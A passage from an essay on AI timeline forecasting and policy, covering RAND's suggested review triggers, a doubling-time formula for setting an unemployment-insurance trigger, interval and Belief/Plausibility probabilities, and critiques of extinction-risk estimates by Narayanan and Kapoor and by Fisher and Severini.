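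Other groups have looked for policies that don't depend on a date. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January meeting where US lawmakers and experts discussed warning signs and "no-regrets" actions. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down.

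But few policies are completely free of regret. Sarma and colleagues point out that early regulation can favour large companies over new ones and discourage research, and that nobody can count the inventions people never pursued.

### A trigger for unemployment insurance

Extra unemployment insurance for workers whom AI replaces shows how the method works. The payments can wait until job losses appear, but work on the law, funding and administration has to begin earlier because Sarma and colleagues expect it to take years. A government could start some of this work now and use a trigger for the rest.

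The right trigger depends on how fast job losses grow. If they grow exponentially,

trigger level = highest acceptable level / 2^(preparation time/doubling time)

Suppose the remaining work takes two years, and the government wants to finish before AI has displaced 1.6 million workers. If the number of displaced workers doubles every year, the trigger for starting the work is 400,000. If it doubles every six months, the trigger falls to 100,000. If it doubles every three months, the trigger is 6,250, which is too few for ordinary employment statistics to detect.

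A planner who uses a trigger therefore still has to forecast, but estimates a doubling time instead of a date. People who underestimate exponential growth will set the trigger too high. If the doubling time might be very short, the only safe choice is to finish the preparations before any trigger is reached.

### Whether AI has already met RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues give two examples of developments that should make planners revise their assumptions about long timelines. The first is AI completing multi-week software projects on its own. Two working weeks are 80 hours, and METR's longest time horizon for public models in November 2026 was 27 hours, so by that measure AI hasn't met the trigger yet. At the current rate, the horizon will reach 80 hours in five to six months.

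But Redwood Research has already reported that AI can often complete massive software tasks if the results are easy to check. The RAND researchers don't specify how reliable the AI must be or which projects count. A government that accepts a few successes on easily checked projects could conclude that AI has met the trigger, while one that wants a 50% success rate on METR's tasks would probably wait until spring 2027.

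The second example is AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. Google's October figures are mixed, since AI wrote more than half of the production code but made only about 12% of code changes without human help. Neither figure measures research directly. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns the results of research, not AI's share of the work.

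Sarma and colleagues recognise that the companies hold the best data, and want them to record AI's share of research in a standard form. Until they do, officials will have to rely on judgment. These triggers only call for a review, which is a small commitment, and the evidence already seems strong enough to justify one.

The RAND researchers warn against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. AI has passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They take this as a sign that thresholds are hard to define in advance and that people will dispute their importance once AI crosses them. The same history could also support stricter commitments, since governments had made no promises and so were free not to act. Governments could compromise by promising a public review within, say, 60 days of a trigger,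 without promising a particular result.

A review may still come too late. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready.

### A range of probabilities instead of one distribution

Even a very broad distribution has an exact median. In an online exchange about the AI 2027 timelines model, one critic argued that the evidence doesn't support such precision. A forecaster choosing a median might have reasons for both 40 and 50 and no way to tell which are stronger. The critic would keep the whole range from 40 to 50, but was still willing to rule out a median of 2060 for AGI as too late. However, intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produced them, and forecasters have had very little feedback about AGI.

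One of the AI 2027 forecasters agreed that nobody can estimate the numbers precisely, but valued the model because it gave people a new framework and made the forecasters' reasoning easier to see. The critic replied that an imprecise forecast would make that reasoning more transparent.

Imprecision in a forecast matters most when a decision is close. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents a $5 million loss if AI arrives early. It is worth buying if the chance of an early arrival is above 20%. A forecast of 25% would justify buying it, but a forecast of "between 10% and 40%" wouldn't settle the question, because the expected benefit would be between $0.5 million and $2 million. The decision would then depend on which end of the range an official planned for. If the precaution prevented a $20 million loss instead, it would be worth buying anywhere in the range.

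In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests reporting ignorance separately. Lohn imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. From these, you might estimate the probability of rolling a star at 1/3. But you know of only one star among six sides, so the evidence for rolling a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. As many as four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is your ignorance.

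Two experts who both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% may therefore mean very different things. One might be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. The other might be 0.1% certain that it will happen and 0.3% certain that it won't, and know nothing about the rest. Lohn wants policymakers to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. The answers would reveal this difference but wouldn't tell policymakers how much to spend. For the second expert, the Plausibility of a catastrophe is 99.7%, which mostly reflects how little they know.

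### Old assumptions in new forecasts

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that probability estimates can rest on an old belief that exponential progress is inevitable. It traces that belief to the historian Henry Adams, who extended the doubling rate of coal extraction to technology and human thought. In 1909 Adams predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, and later Kurzweil also presented runaway progress as inevitable. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but he thinks successive, ever steeper S-curves will add up to exponential growth.

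Bostrom rejected these arguments in *Superintelligence* and relied on expert surveys instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that the experts' answers still reflected the old belief, which looked more scientific when expressed as a probability. They note that only 31% of the people invited to one survey responded, and that about 68% of respondents came from conferences run by the survey's creators.

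This criticism has less force against later surveys. AI Impacts took more care to avoid such bias, and the median date for human-level AI in its 2023 survey was still 2047. A belief common in the field could have influenced those answers too, but people can hold a belief for historical reasons and still be right. Measurements such as METR's don't depend on Kurzweil's law, though anyone who extends them many years ahead has to assume the trend will last.

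The sceptics' curves also depend on assumptions. Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini put the US figure at about 92% and rising. They describe three possible futures, in which obstacles to innovation grow faster than new ideas, at the same rate or more slowly. These roughly correspond to r, the returns to AI research, being below, equal to or above 1. A forecaster can assign a probability to each future, but then has to explain where those probabilities come from.

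### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters can't explain their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI well enough. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, but there are no past cases comparable to extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with data on smaller impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a high estimate among AI experts was at least 100 times a low estimate among superforecasters.

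A good record on other questions doesn't show that someone can judge very small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With the Brier score, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster score higher. Forecasters could therefore greatly exaggerate rare risks without anyone noticing.

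They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom should be able to justify doing so to reasonable people who disagree, and that it can't do this with an unexplained number.

Only part of this applies to AI timelines. A 30% chance that AI reaches some level within four years isn't a tiny risk, and forecasters can test themselves on earlier milestones. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting milestones, although they worry that forecasters choose narrow targets to make the forecasts easy to score. They agreed with a 96% forecast on Metaculus that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance on graduate exams.

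### The probabilities implied by a budget

A government that refuses to state probabilities still has to divide its money. Suppose it spends 10% of its AI budget preparing for an early arrival and believes that each dollar spent this way does twice as much good as a dollar spent elsewhere. By the hedging formula, it is acting as if an early arrival had about a 5% chance. If it stated that figure, critics could compare it with Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, or with the much higher forecasts from AI 2027. Without a stated probability, nobody can tell whether the government doubts that AI will come early, doubts that preparation would help, or has not thought about it.

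A budget doesn't always reveal what officials believe, because it also reflects political bargaining and what earlier governments funded. A stated probability can also look more scientific than it is, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Giving a range and the reasons for it would reduce that danger and still let critics dispute the numbers.

The different approaches lead to similar advice on many policies. Sarma and colleagues favour independent testing of AI, forecasts of near-term milestones and policies that work across many scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. Ord's case for hedging also supports preparing before experts agree.

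They are more likely to disagree about expensive restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that the risk is uncertain and could be high, so policies should also help in that case. Sarma and colleagues want security policies to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. A long pause in AI development might prevent a disaster if dangerous AI is close, but waste years of useful progress if it isn't. No choice about a pause works well in every scenario, so officials have to judge how likely each scenario is.
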